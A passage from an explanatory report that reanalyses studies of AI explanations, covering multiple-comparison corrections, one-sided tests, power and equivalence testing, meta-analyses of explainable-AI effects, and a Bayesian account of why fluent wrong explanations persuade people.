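The questioning chatbot had the clearest benefit, although it took nearly twice as long and the evidence was only just significant (p = .048). Like the nutrition facts without an answer, it made people work with the information. People who skim the reasons and take the answer learn little from true reasons, and presumably little from false ones. A design that makes people work with the reasons should help them learn more when the reasons are true, but it could also make them more likely to remember false ones. Neither study tested this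 risk, because Gajos and Mamykina's simulated AI was always right and Asher and colleagues planted no errors in their tutor.

The fencing task shows how an experiment with planted errors could test what people learn from a wrong explanation. One problem divides a yard into three sections with two internal fences parallel to the sides of length *x*. The correct equation contains 4*x*, for the two outer sides and the two internal fences. A tutor could give that equation but falsely explain that the 4*x* comes from counting each internal fence twice, because it borders two sections. Since the equation is right, a learner who believed this explanation would have no reason to suspect it. With three internal fences, however, the false rule gives 6*x*, while the correct equation contains 5*x*.

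A test question like that would identify the people who had learned the false rule, which neither overall accuracy nor a general score for descriptions can do. In the building study, for instance, a participant who mistook an Art Deco tower for a Georgian building may have been applying the false rule about vertical lines or may have guessed.

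## Which findings survive correction for multiple comparisons?

Most of the large effects survive correction, but several claims in abstracts don't. People shown badly misplaced heatmaps did worse than people shown correct ones, and this result holds even under the strictest correction. In the building study, people given wrong explanations were less accurate than people given correct ones while the AI's help was on the screen, and this difference holds under the usual corrections. When they later worked without the AI, the difference was not significant at the 5% level under any of those corrections.

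### Why more tests produce more false positives

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. If a researcher runs three independent tests like this, the chance of no false positives is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 14%. This is the *familywise error rate*, where the family is the set of tests that the researcher counts together. With six independent tests, the rate is about 26%.

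The tests in the building study weren't independent, because each one involved the same 40 people who had read wrong explanations. If those 40 happened to be bad at recognising buildings, they would look worse than every other group. False positives therefore tend to occur together, so the chance of getting at least one is somewhat below the 14% expected from independent tests. It can't exceed 15% (three tests at 5% each), however the tests are related.

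### Three ways to correct

The Bonferroni procedure divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, a p-value must be .0125 or lower to be significant. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are related.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and is never stricter than Bonferroni:

1. Put the p-values in order, smallest first.
2. Compare the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests.
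3. If it passes, compare the next one with 5% divided by the number of tests still left, and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that fails. That one and all larger ones are not significant.

Even with the extra leniency, the chance of accepting any false difference is at most 5%. Suppose that two of the four differences are real and two are not. Before a researcher accepts her first false difference, she can have accepted at most the two real ones, so at least two tests are left and the limit is at most 2.5%. The chance that either false difference has a p-value below 2.5% is at most 5%.

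The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With four tests, a researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/4, the second with 5% × 2/4, and so on. She then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and declares that result significant, along with every result that has a smaller p-value. The standard guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way.

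With four invented p-values, the three procedures give three different answers:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| .010 | .0125 | .0125 | .0125 |
| .015 | .0125 | .0167 | .0250 |
| .030 | .0125 | .0250 | .0375 |
| .045 | .0125 | .0500 | .0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The last p-value is within its Holm limit, but the procedure has already stopped at .030.

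Which error rate to control depends on how the results will be used. Someone screening 500 features of an explanation for later study can tolerate a few false leads, so controlling the false discovery rate makes sense. If a paper's headline could rest on any one of three comparisons, a single false positive is enough to make it wrong, so the familywise error rate is the better choice.

Papers often report corrected p-values instead of using a stricter significance threshold. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. No corrected value may be smaller than the one before it or larger than 1.

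### Recalculating the building study

Spitzer and colleagues used Holm's procedure to compare the group with wrong explanations with each of the other three groups. The appendix of their January 2025 preprint lists the t statistics (each difference divided by its standard error) and p-values for accuracy, so readers can check the corrections. The uncorrected p-values below for the written descriptions are recomputed from those t statistics.

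| Wrong explanations compared with | Uncorrected p | Published corrected p | Holm with three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy with the AI's help* | | | |
| Correct explanations | .010 | .021 | .031 |
| Advice only | .293 | .293 | .59 |
| No AI | .999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| *Accuracy on the final test* | | | |
| Correct explanations | .043 | .085 | .128 |
| Advice only | .356 | .356 | .71 |
| No AI | .986 | .986 | .986 |
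| *Describing the styles* | | | |
| Advice only | .015 | .046 | .046 |
| Correct explanations | .052 | .104 | .104 |
| No AI | .241 | .241 | .241 |

The published corrected p-values for accuracy fit a family of two tests. The correction doubled the smallest p-value on the final test from .043 (.0427 before rounding) to .085 and left the next one, .356, unchanged. With three tests, it would have tripled the first and doubled the second. The corrected values for the descriptions, however, fit a family of three.

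Correction matters most for the final test. The preprint treats p-values below .10 as significant and counts .085 as support for the hypothesis that wrong explanations impair what people can do alone. Correcting for three tests raises the p-value to .128, above even that lenient threshold. The journal version no longer claims support for the hypothesis. The result for accuracy with the AI's help is stronger, since its p-value of .031 is still below .05. But correcting for the number of tests doesn't account for the head start of the group with correct explanations.

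One could argue for a family of two comparisons on the grounds that the comparison with no AI mainly tests the effect of the label and so belongs with a different question. That would be a good reason if the researchers had settled on it beforehand and applied it to all three outcomes. The corrected p-value against advice only would then be .031 for the descriptions and would stay at .085 for the final test. The later loss of accuracy therefore isn't significant at 5% with either family.

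One could also put all nine tests in one family, because a loss on any of the three outcomes could have been presented as a misinformation effect. The Holm-adjusted p-values are then .094 for accuracy with the AI's help and .12 for the descriptions, and the Benjamini–Hochberg values are about .07 for both, so nothing survives at 5%. This seems too strict, because the researchers asked a separate question about each outcome, but the evidence is weak enough that the choice of family matters.

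### What one-sided tests hide

All of these p-values come from one-sided tests, which checked only whether people with wrong explanations did worse. When they did, the p-value is half that of a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction. When they did better, the p-value rises towards 1 as the difference grows.

With the AI's help, people given wrong explanations scored 25 points higher than people with no AI. This is the largest difference in the first table, with a t statistic of 5.64. Its published p-value is 1.000, which a reader skimming the appendix could easily take to mean there was no difference. On the final test, the same comparison gave a t statistic of 2.24 and a p-value of .986, which the preprint reports as not significant.

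Running the tests in both directions and applying Holm to each set of three gives a different picture:

| Wrong explanations compared with | Difference in points | Two-sided p after Holm |
|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy with the AI's help* | | |
| Correct explanations | −6.5 | .042 |
| Advice only | −1.9 | .59 |
| No AI | +25.2 | below .001 |
| *Accuracy on the final test* | | |
| Correct explanations | −9.2 | .17 |
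| Advice only | −2.1 | .71 |
| No AI | +12.1 | .084 |
| *Describing the styles* | | |
| Advice only | −7.8 | .092 |
| Correct explanations | −5.4 | .21 |
| No AI | −2.6 | .48 |

The strongest of the three final-test results is now that people did better after right answers with wrong explanations than after no AI help (p ≈ .028 before correction). At the preprint's own 10% threshold, this would be the only significant finding about later accuracy. The right answers probably explain the benefit, but the result would still matter to a school choosing between a flawed tutor and no tutor.

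The evidence from the written descriptions also weakens, from .046 to .092, so it now depends on accepting a one-sided test.

Before running the study, Spitzer and colleagues publicly preregistered hypotheses that predicted harm, so their one-sided tests aren't cheating. A one-sided test is reasonable if researchers would treat a result in the other direction exactly like no result. That is hard to defend here, since the preprint discusses the benefits of AI help.

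### The case against correcting

Baer and colleagues made five planned comparisons between levels of heatmap accuracy and did not correct for them, reasoning that each addresses a distinct question. Someone deciding whether to improve a heatmap from 85% to 100% overlap needs the answer for that step, and it is odd to demand stronger evidence for it just because the paper also tested the step from 55% to 70%.

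Correction reduces false alarms, but it also makes real effects easier to miss. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 8.6 points in any one comparison. Under Bonferroni with five tests, that chance would fall to about 56%, raising the chance of missing a real loss of that size from 20% to about 44%. Strict correction is therefore a bad trade-off if a missed harm is worse than a false alarm, as it may well be for a medical device.

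In this study the argument turns out not to matter, because Holm leaves every conclusion as it was at the 5% level:

| Overlaps compared | Uncorrected p | Holm with five tests |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 100% | .00002 | .0001 |
| 70% and 100% | .00012 | .0005 |
| 70% and 85% | .006 | .018 |
| 85% and 100% | .059 | .118 |
| 55% and 70% | .232 | .232 |

Each comparison also had a non-inferiority test, making ten tests in all. Even when all ten are corrected together, the drop from 85% to 70% overlap remains significant (adjusted p ≈ .04). So does the non-inferiority result ruling out a loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55% overlap (adjusted p ≈ .01).

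Whether to correct should depend mostly on how the researcher combines the results into a claim. If one significant result among several tests is enough to support the claim, each extra test adds another chance of a false positive, so correction is needed. If every test must be significant, extra tests make a false claim less likely, so no correction is needed. In the preprint of the building study, one significant comparison out of three was counted as support for the hypothesis about later accuracy, so that claim needs correction. A hypothesis that people given wrong explanations do worse than all three other groups would have failed even without correction.

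Khanna and colleagues preregistered the drug experiment. Their main hypothesis was that explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. They report no correction for multiple tests, and this hypothesis doesn't need one because both tests must succeed to support it. In their regression, the interval for the harm implies a p-value of about .04. If the two effects were counted as a family, Bonferroni would raise that to about .08. Holm would leave it at about .04, because it applies the stricter threshold to the benefit, which has a far smaller p-value.

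Some other results are significant whichever procedure is used. In the three-group trial with medical students, for example, the p-value for the loss from misleading explanations is still very small after multiplying by three. The bird study is closer to the significance threshold. Novices were less likely to switch to correct advice when the photographs didn't fit it (p = .01), but two levels of expertise and two kinds of explanation make four such comparisons, and Holm's correction raises the p-value to about .04.

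### Subgroups and secondary results

Preregistration lets readers see which tests the researchers planned, so they can count them. It also limits less visible choices, such as whom to exclude. Spitzer and colleagues recruited 186 people and analysed 160, using exclusion rules they had set in advance. Without such rules, a researcher could try several ways of excluding people and report only the one that gave the best result. No correction could account for the unreported analyses.

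But a preregistered study can still contain many unplanned or secondary tests. The building study's regressions also tested the four background measures they adjusted for, such as mental workload, against each of the three outcomes, for a total of 12 tests. Three had p-values below .10 (.068, .078 and .097). If none of the measures were related to the outcomes and the tests were independent, there would still be about an 11% chance of three or more results below .10, so this is weak evidence that any of the measures matters. After correction, none of the results comes close to significance. Spitzer and colleagues still base design advice on them, including that developers should limit the workload that explanations impose and adapt explanations to how useful each person finds the AI. These tests don't support that advice, though it may be sensible.

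Baer and colleagues were more cautious with a similar pattern. They correlated five ratings of the explanations with accuracy in each of the four groups. In the three groups with displaced heatmaps, most of the 15 correlations were near zero, but two reached .25 and .22, which the researchers attributed to sampling variability. With about 50 people per group, chance alone should produce roughly two correlations out of 15 at least as far from zero as .22.

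The drug experiment's subgroup results are harder to judge because Khanna and colleagues label the analysis exploratory but feature it in the abstract. They report nine tests of whether the effect of explanations depended on a student's competence, confidence or both. The smallest p-value is about .02, which the Holm correction raises to about .2. They calculate from the subgroup estimates that explaining advice only to less competent doctors would be worth $2.59 billion a year, compared with $1.82 billion for explaining it to everyone. The underlying gains in accuracy are 4.7 and 3.3 points, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.3, so these estimates are too imprecise to show which policy is better.

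They also tested whether explanations raised over-reliance more when the AI's advice came with probabilities. They measured reliance by how accurate a student would have to believe the AI was to revise their answer as much as they did. When the advice was wrong, the difference between formats had a p-value between .05 and .10. Correcting for a second test, on right advice, would raise it to between .10 and .20. This measure therefore also gives little support to the idea that probabilities make misleading explanations more harmful.

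### A large study of skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment that raises the same problem, in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was wrong about two of them. Participants saw its prediction with a confidence figure alone, or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can analyse images.

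| Change in accuracy with the AI's help, in points | AI right | AI wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 23.2 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 24.8 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 27.9 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 34.5 |

The "double-edged sword" finding is that the gap between results when the AI was right and when it was wrong was 11.3 points wider with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = .032). Xu and colleagues compared each of the three kinds of explanation with the prediction alone, and the other two p-values were .37 and .78. A Holm correction for the three tests raises .032 to about .096, which is not significant at the .05 level. Written explanations also didn't differ significantly from the prediction alone when the AI was right (p = .18) or when it was wrong (p = .11).

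The p-value of .032 could be accepted without correction if the researchers had named written explanations as their main interest in advance, but the preprint's methods mention neither a preregistration nor a correction. The pattern matches the results of the drug experiment, which is a better reason to believe it than the p-value. These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026).

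A secondary result covers cases where the AI was right but its explanation was poor, based on three dermatologists' ratings of how correct and informative it was. In these cases, people gained about 11 points more from written explanations than from heatmaps, and about 9 points more than from similar images. Xu and colleagues conclude that the public trusts fluent text even when its quality is low.

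The preprint gives two sets of p-values for text's advantage over heatmaps and over similar images. They are .002 and .011 in the main text, but .020 and .041 in the supplementary table. There are eight such comparisons, one for each combination of right or wrong advice, good or poor explanation, and heatmaps or similar images. With the main text's figures, the advantage over heatmaps survives Holm correction (adjusted p about .016), but the advantage over similar images doesn't (about .08). With the supplementary table's figures, neither survives, even under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction (about .11 for both).

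## How should a null or a negative result be read?

A non-significant result means little until you know how large an effect the study could have missed. In the building study, people who had read wrong explanations scored 2 points lower on the final test than people who had seen only advice. The difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 9. A significant negative result also needs checking, because the study may have compared wrong explanations with correct ones rather than with no explanation.

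### What a non-significant result leaves open

A p-value above .05 means that the data would not be very surprising if the true difference were zero, but they might be no more surprising if it were 5 points. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the conclusion was based on a non-significant test.

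A confidence interval shows which effect sizes a nonsignificant test does not rule out. Spitzer and colleagues report a t statistic of −0.371 for the final test. Dividing the difference of −2.1 points by t gives a standard error of 5.6 points, and the 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the difference. The same calculation works for the other two outcomes.

| Wrong explanations compared with advice only | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
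|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the AI's help | −1.9 | −8.7 to +5.0 |
| Accuracy on the final test | −2.1 | −13.3 to +9.1 |
| Describing the styles | −7.8 | −14.8 to −0.7 |

The first two differences are almost the same size, but the second is much less certain. These intervals don't allow for multiple comparisons.

*Power* is the chance that a study will find a significant difference when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, made up of 1.96 to reach the threshold and another 0.84 so that 80% of estimates exceed it. With a standard error of 5.6 points, the true difference must be about 16 points, or about 14 with the one-sided tests that Spitzer and colleagues used.

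With 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more. The advice-only group improved by 13.7 points between the first test and the last. Wrong explanations would therefore have had to cancel everything people learned from the labels for the study to reliably detect the harm. If the true loss were 5 points, even a one-sided test would detect it only about 22% of the time.

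Detecting a 5-point loss with 80% power would take about 400 people per group, because halving the detectable difference requires four times as many people. Lengthening the test would be easier than recruiting more people. Much of the variation between participants comes from testing each person on only six photographs, so testing the same 160 people on 24 photographs could probably detect a difference of about 11 points.

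One null result shouldn't settle a question, as two studies of dermatologists show. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice improved accuracy, but adding explanations brought no significant further gain (p = .34, 116 participants). That result didn't show that the gain was zero. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, dermatologists were 2.8 points more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone (p = .013, 76 participants).

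Sometimes a null result occurs because the explanations had little to add to people's own judgments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people judged whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers estimated that the best accuracy achievable from people's judgments and the explanations together was barely higher than the best achievable from the judgments alone. The small gain in the original experiment was therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether people would have ignored a more informative explanation.

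### Ruling out a loss that matters

A test can show that a difference is probably smaller than some amount that matters, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers have to choose that amount, called the margin, before they see the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where patients rate their pain on a 100-millimetre line. They say they feel slightly better when their rating changes by about 9 millimetres, so a treatment whose effect is certainly smaller than that isn't worth much to them.

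In a *non-inferiority test*, researchers start by assuming that the true loss is at least as large as the margin. If the data would be surprising under that assumption, they reject it and conclude that any loss is smaller. In an *equivalence test*, they do this in both directions, to rule out a large gain as well as a large loss. At the 5% level, the test succeeds when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two margins.

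An equivalence test needs more people when its margin is smaller. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, then by Lakens's figures a test with a margin of 10 points needs about 70 people per group for 80% power, even if the true difference is zero. A margin of 4 points needs about 430 per group, and a margin of 2 points needs about 1,700.

Baer and colleagues set a margin of 10 percentage points in their heatmap experiment, or two extra mistakes in 20 curves. They ran two tests on each comparison, one for whether accuracy had fallen at all and one for whether they could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

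| Verdict | Loss detected? | Loss of 10 points or more ruled out? | Example: change in accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful reduction | Yes | No | From 85% to 70% overlap: −8.1 (−14.2 to −1.9) |
| Small but detectable | Yes | Yes | None |
| No meaningful difference | No | Yes | From 70% to 55% overlap: −1.9 (−7.0 to +3.2) |
| Inconclusive | No | No | From 100% to 85% overlap: −6.6 (−14.8 to +1.7) |

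A conventional test would find neither of the last two differences significant, but the two results support different conclusions. The data rule out a 10-point loss between 70% and 55% overlap (p = .001). Between 100% and 85%, they are compatible with a loss of almost 15 points or with none (p = .206 for the test against the margin), so they don't show whether a heatmap with 85% overlap is good enough.

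Baer and colleagues' study was less precise than they had planned. They assumed a standard deviation of 17.3 points, which would have let them detect a loss as small as 8.6 points with 80% power. With fully correct heatmaps, the actual standard deviation was 23.7, because some people worked out the rule and others stayed near chance. This raised the smallest loss they could detect between 100% and 85% correctness to about 10 points. If the true loss is the observed 6.6 points, a new study would need roughly 125 people per group to detect it with the same power.

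The floor effect weakens the conclusion of "no meaningful difference". People with 70% overlap scored only 4.4 points above guessing, so a further 10-point loss was hardly possible and the test was almost certain to produce this result. "Meaningful reduction" also slightly overstates the evidence, since the label covers any detected loss that might exceed the margin. Between 85% and 70% overlap, the true loss could be as small as 2 points.

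In the building study, we can rule out that wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 10 points or more, compared with advice only, while the AI's help was on the screen (p ≈ .01), but we can't rule out a loss that large on the final test (p ≈ .08). Spitzer and colleagues didn't set the 10-point margin in advance, so the first result is less secure than one from a planned test.

### Is one effect larger than another?

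Teng and colleagues found a large, significant loss from misleading explanations and a small, non-significant gain from correct ones. These two separate results alone don't show that wrong explanations harm more than correct ones help.

In the blog post *the difference* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives an example of two experiments. One finds an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is clearly significant. The other finds an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which clearly isn't. The effects differ by 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14. That difference is only about one standard error from zero, so the two experiments give no good evidence that the effects differ. Gelman and Hal Stern later made the same point in a well-known article.

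Even p-values that are far apart can come from similar results. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = .2, which most researchers would dismiss, with p = .005, which many would find convincing. If both come from identical experiments, the gap between the two estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error, too small to be statistically significant. Researchers often conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles found this mistake in about half of those whose design made it possible.

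Baer and colleagues point out that their results could be misread, because the loss from 85% to 70% overlap was significant and the similar loss from 100% to 85% was not. In a direct test using their published averages and standard deviations, the second loss was 1.5 points larger than the first, with an interval from 11 points smaller to 14 points larger. The data therefore don't show that the first 15% of displacement is any safer than the next 15%.

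To test whether wrong explanations harm more than correct ones help, let *A*, *W* and *C* be the average scores with advice only, wrong explanations and correct explanations. The harm is *A* − *W* and the benefit is *C* − *A*, so the asymmetry is:

(*A* − *W*) − (*C* − *A*) = 2*A* − *W* − *C*

A positive result means that wrong explanations harm people more than correct ones help them. The estimate is fragile because the advice-only group is used in both comparisons. If that group happens to contain unusually able people, wrong explanations will look more harmful and correct ones less helpful. In Gelman's example, the two effects came from separate experiments, so a chance difference in one group couldn't distort both.

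On the building study's final test, the asymmetry is 2 × 65.4 − 63.3 − 72.5, or about −5 points, so the measured benefit was larger than the harm. The standard error is about 9 points, with an interval from −23 to +13. The group with correct explanations had a head start, and if we allow for it by using each group's gain between the two tests, the asymmetry becomes +2.5 points, with an interval from −17 to +22. The sign depends on the measure, and we can't tell from either one whether the harm or the benefit is larger.

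In the trial with medical students, where the no-AI group takes the place of *A*, the 10-point asymmetry has a standard error of about 3.2 points if every answer is independent, so the interval runs from about 4 to 16. This is much better evidence that the two effects differed, whatever the reason, but the answers are probably not all independent, so the interval is probably too narrow.

### Repeated answers from the same people and items

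Each group in the trial gave 925 answers, but had only 37 students. A student who trusts one misleading explanation may well trust the next, so 25 answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of 25 people. Treating all 925 answers as independent makes the standard error too small.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example in which a researcher measures each of ten people twice. If the researcher treats the 20 measurements as coming from 20 different people, the correlation needed for significance falls from .63 to .44.

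How much this matters depends on how similar one person's answers are. With *m* answers per person and a correlation of *r* between any two of them, the true variance of a group's average is larger than the naive one by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With 25 answers per student and a correlation of .05 between a student's answers, the variance increases by a factor of 2.2. The standard error of the asymmetry rises from 3.2 points to about 4.7, and the interval widens to 1 to 19 points. With a correlation of .10, the interval includes zero. The correlation may be close to zero among students who were guessing, but it could be higher in the group with misleading explanations if some students believed nearly all of the explanations and others believed very few.

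Items cause the same problem, since some misleading explanations fooled far more students than others. Recruiting more students wouldn't help, because testing a thousand people on the same two explanations would show precisely how persuasive those two are but reveal little about misleading explanations in general.

A *mixed model* deals with both problems by estimating how much people and items vary. A simple version for a three-group trial is:

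log-odds of a right answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × wrong + *b*₂ × correct + person + item

"Wrong" and "correct" are each 1 for participants in that group and 0 for everyone else, so *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the effects of the two kinds of explanation relative to the comparison group. The "person" term accounts for some participants doing better than others, and the "item" term accounts for some questions being harder. A fuller version also allows the effect of an explanation to vary by item, which is needed to generalize to explanations the researchers didn't use. The test for asymmetry is whether *b*₁ + *b*₂ differs from zero. Because the model uses log-odds, the result can differ from that of a test in percentage points, particularly when scores are near 0% or 100%.

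Many studies account for only part of this problem. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* grouped answers by participant when it tested whether the effect of explanations depended on the accuracy of the advice. Spitzer and colleagues' mixed model likewise accounts for differences between people but not between photographs. They drew each person's photographs at random from larger sets, so all four groups should have seen about equally many hard buildings. But the wrong explanations all accompanied the same 30 photographs, and GPT-4o wrote them from a single prompt. Another prompt might have produced more memorable falsehoods. Makin and Orban de Xivry also warn that mixed models are easy to misuse.

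### Worse than which group, and on which items?

Readers of a negative result should first check what the comparison was. In a preprint by Spitzer and colleagues, performance during the task was significantly lower with wrong explanations than with correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues also describe a "dark side" of explanations, in which wrong ones lower performance compared with advice alone, but that difference was not significant.

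The groups also need to have started at the same level. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant difference in first scores (p = .498) and took this to mean that the groups began with comparable knowledge. This again treats a null result as evidence of no difference, although the interval for the initial lead of the group with correct explanations over the group with wrong ones runs from about −3 to +17 points. A significance test isn't much use here anyway, because a chance lead can distort the final comparison even if it isn't significant.

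An average can also hide opposite effects on items where the advice is right and items where it is wrong, and explanations can affect more than accuracy. Marusich and colleagues found no significant effect on average accuracy, but persuasive explanations made decisions slower and their timing more variable.

Statistically significant losses in small studies tend to overstate the real loss. On the building study's final test, a loss had to be about 9 points to be significant in a one-sided comparison with the advice-only group. If the real loss were 5 points, every significant loss in such a study would overstate it by at least 80%. The size of a striking loss in a small experiment is therefore provisional, even when its direction is probably right.

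### What meta-analyses find

Counting significant results is a poor way to combine studies. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with AI. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. This mix could reflect real differences between settings, but small studies of a single modest effect would also produce many null results.

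A meta-analysis averages effect sizes across studies, giving more weight to more precise studies. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Compared with AI advice alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 participants.

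An average benefit of 0.09 standard deviations would be about 2 points on a test like the final one in the building study, where the standard deviation is about 23 points. If we regard anything below 0.2 standard deviations as too small to matter, this benefit is detectable but negligible, because the whole interval lies below 0.2. An experiment with 50 people per group would detect an effect of 0.09 only about 7% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take more than 1,900 people per group.

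Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how much its design or reporting could have distorted the result. The main concerns were poorly described random assignment and missing checks of whether the groups differed at the start. Some studies also excluded more than 10% of participants or gave no analysis plan.

| Risk of bias | Number of studies in the review | Effect of adding explanations to AI advice, in standard deviations |
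|---|---|---|
| Low | 17 | 0.05 (p = .38) |
| Some concerns | 12 | 0.11 (p = .02) |
| High | 4 | 0.28 (p < .01) |

Haag tested the difference between the three groups directly, and it was significant (p = .02). This is better evidence than the p-values in the table, though only four studies had a high risk of bias. Without those four, the average effect fell from 0.09 to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = .06). The estimate hardly changed, so the loss of significance doesn't show that the benefit disappeared. The most trustworthy studies suggest a benefit close to zero, which is a more useful finding than the change in significance.

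A check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily, found no sign of it (p = .52). Haag infers that bias is unlikely to have distorted the results, but a non-significant check can't establish that.

We can learn little about wrong explanations from these averages. Haag couldn't test whether the validity of the explanations mattered, because most studies didn't report it. Haag also excluded experiments that gave explanations only after a task, to help with the next one, so the meta-analysis measures aided performance rather than learning. Results varied between studies more than chance would explain, so an average near zero could include some settings where explanations help and others where they do harm.

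In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis to see whether feedback, meaning telling participants the right answers, accounts for some of that variation. The meta-analysis had compared people working with an AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In studies that gave explanations but no feedback, people working with an AI did worse than that benchmark by 0.31 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48 worse; a credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval). In studies that gave both, they did better by 0.30, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better.

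The negative figure doesn't mean that the explanations did harm. Suppose an AI scores 90% alone, people with its advice score 80%, and people with its advice and explanations score 85%. The explanations raised people's score by 5 points, but that score is still 5 points below the AI's.

The role of feedback is also uncertain. Only ten of the 74 studies gave any, and none randomly assigned who got it, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues found strong evidence that feedback was associated with better results in studies with explanations, and no evidence of this in studies without them. They conclude that feedback matters most when people also get explanations. But they are again comparing a clear result with an unclear one, and they report no direct test of whether feedback made more difference in studies with explanations than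 in studies without them.

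## Why do wrong explanations persuade people?

Wrong explanations probably persuade people because people take a good explanation as a sign that the answer is right, and a wrong answer can come with an explanation that looks just as good. In experiments that tested parts of this directly, adding an explanation to a wrong answer could make people believe it more, and longer or more confident wording made them surer. It is less clear that good writing itself persuades them. The idea that people will accept any reason, even an empty one, has weak support, and the idea that a false explanation still influences people after it is corrected comes from memory research that didn't involve AI.

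### Good writing as a sign of accuracy

People who don't understand something often hesitate, hedge or lose track of their point when they explain it, so a listener can reasonably take a fluent explanation as some evidence that the speaker knows the answer. Khanna and colleagues argue that this inference fails with a language model, which writes just as fluently when it is wrong.

They turn this into a model based on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a question has five options and the AI is right with probability *μ*. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the other four. If someone gave option B a probability of *p* beforehand and the AI recommends B, their new belief in B should be:

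*p* × *μ* / (*p* × *μ* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *μ*) / 4)

Someone might give 60% to A and 10% to each of four other options before the AI chooses B. If they treat the AI as 73% accurate, the weight on B is 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073, and the combined weight on the other four options is 0.9 × 0.0675 = 0.061. Their belief in B rises from 10% to about 55%, and their belief in A falls to 30%. If they treat the AI as 88% accurate, their belief in B rises to about 77%, and their belief in A falls to 16%. So if A was right, the extra trust roughly halves their remaining belief in the correct answer.

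The model multiplies the weight of the recommended answer by exp(*λq*), where *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and *λ* is how strongly that impression sways the reader. For someone who ignores explanations, *λ* is zero and the multiplier is 1. Moving B from 55% to 77% takes a multiplier of about 2.7. In the model, right and wrong advice get the same average boost, so explanations help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong.

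The AI in the drug experiment was right 73% of the time. After reading explanations of correct advice, students revised their answers as if they thought it was right 88% of the time. But students who saw no explanations also trusted the AI more than its accuracy justified.

| Accuracy implied by students' revisions | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
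| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

In the worked case, an implied accuracy of 83.9% would move B to about 70% without the explanation, so the explanation adds only about 7 points. With the figures for wrong advice, the explanation moves B from 58% to 63%. Khanna and colleagues write in their abstract that physicians treat explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it is, but 10.9 of those points were there without any explanation. It is also debatable whether this is excess trust, because students were told only that the AI was right more than 70% of the time.

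Explanations didn't make students worse at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by implied accuracies, which account for a student's starting belief. The gap in implied accuracy between right and wrong advice was 8.1 points without explanations and 9.0 with them. Khanna and colleagues argue that students did get worse, because explanations increased their revisions more when the advice was wrong. But right advice often matches what a student already thinks, which leaves less to revise.

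### Does explanation quality track accuracy?

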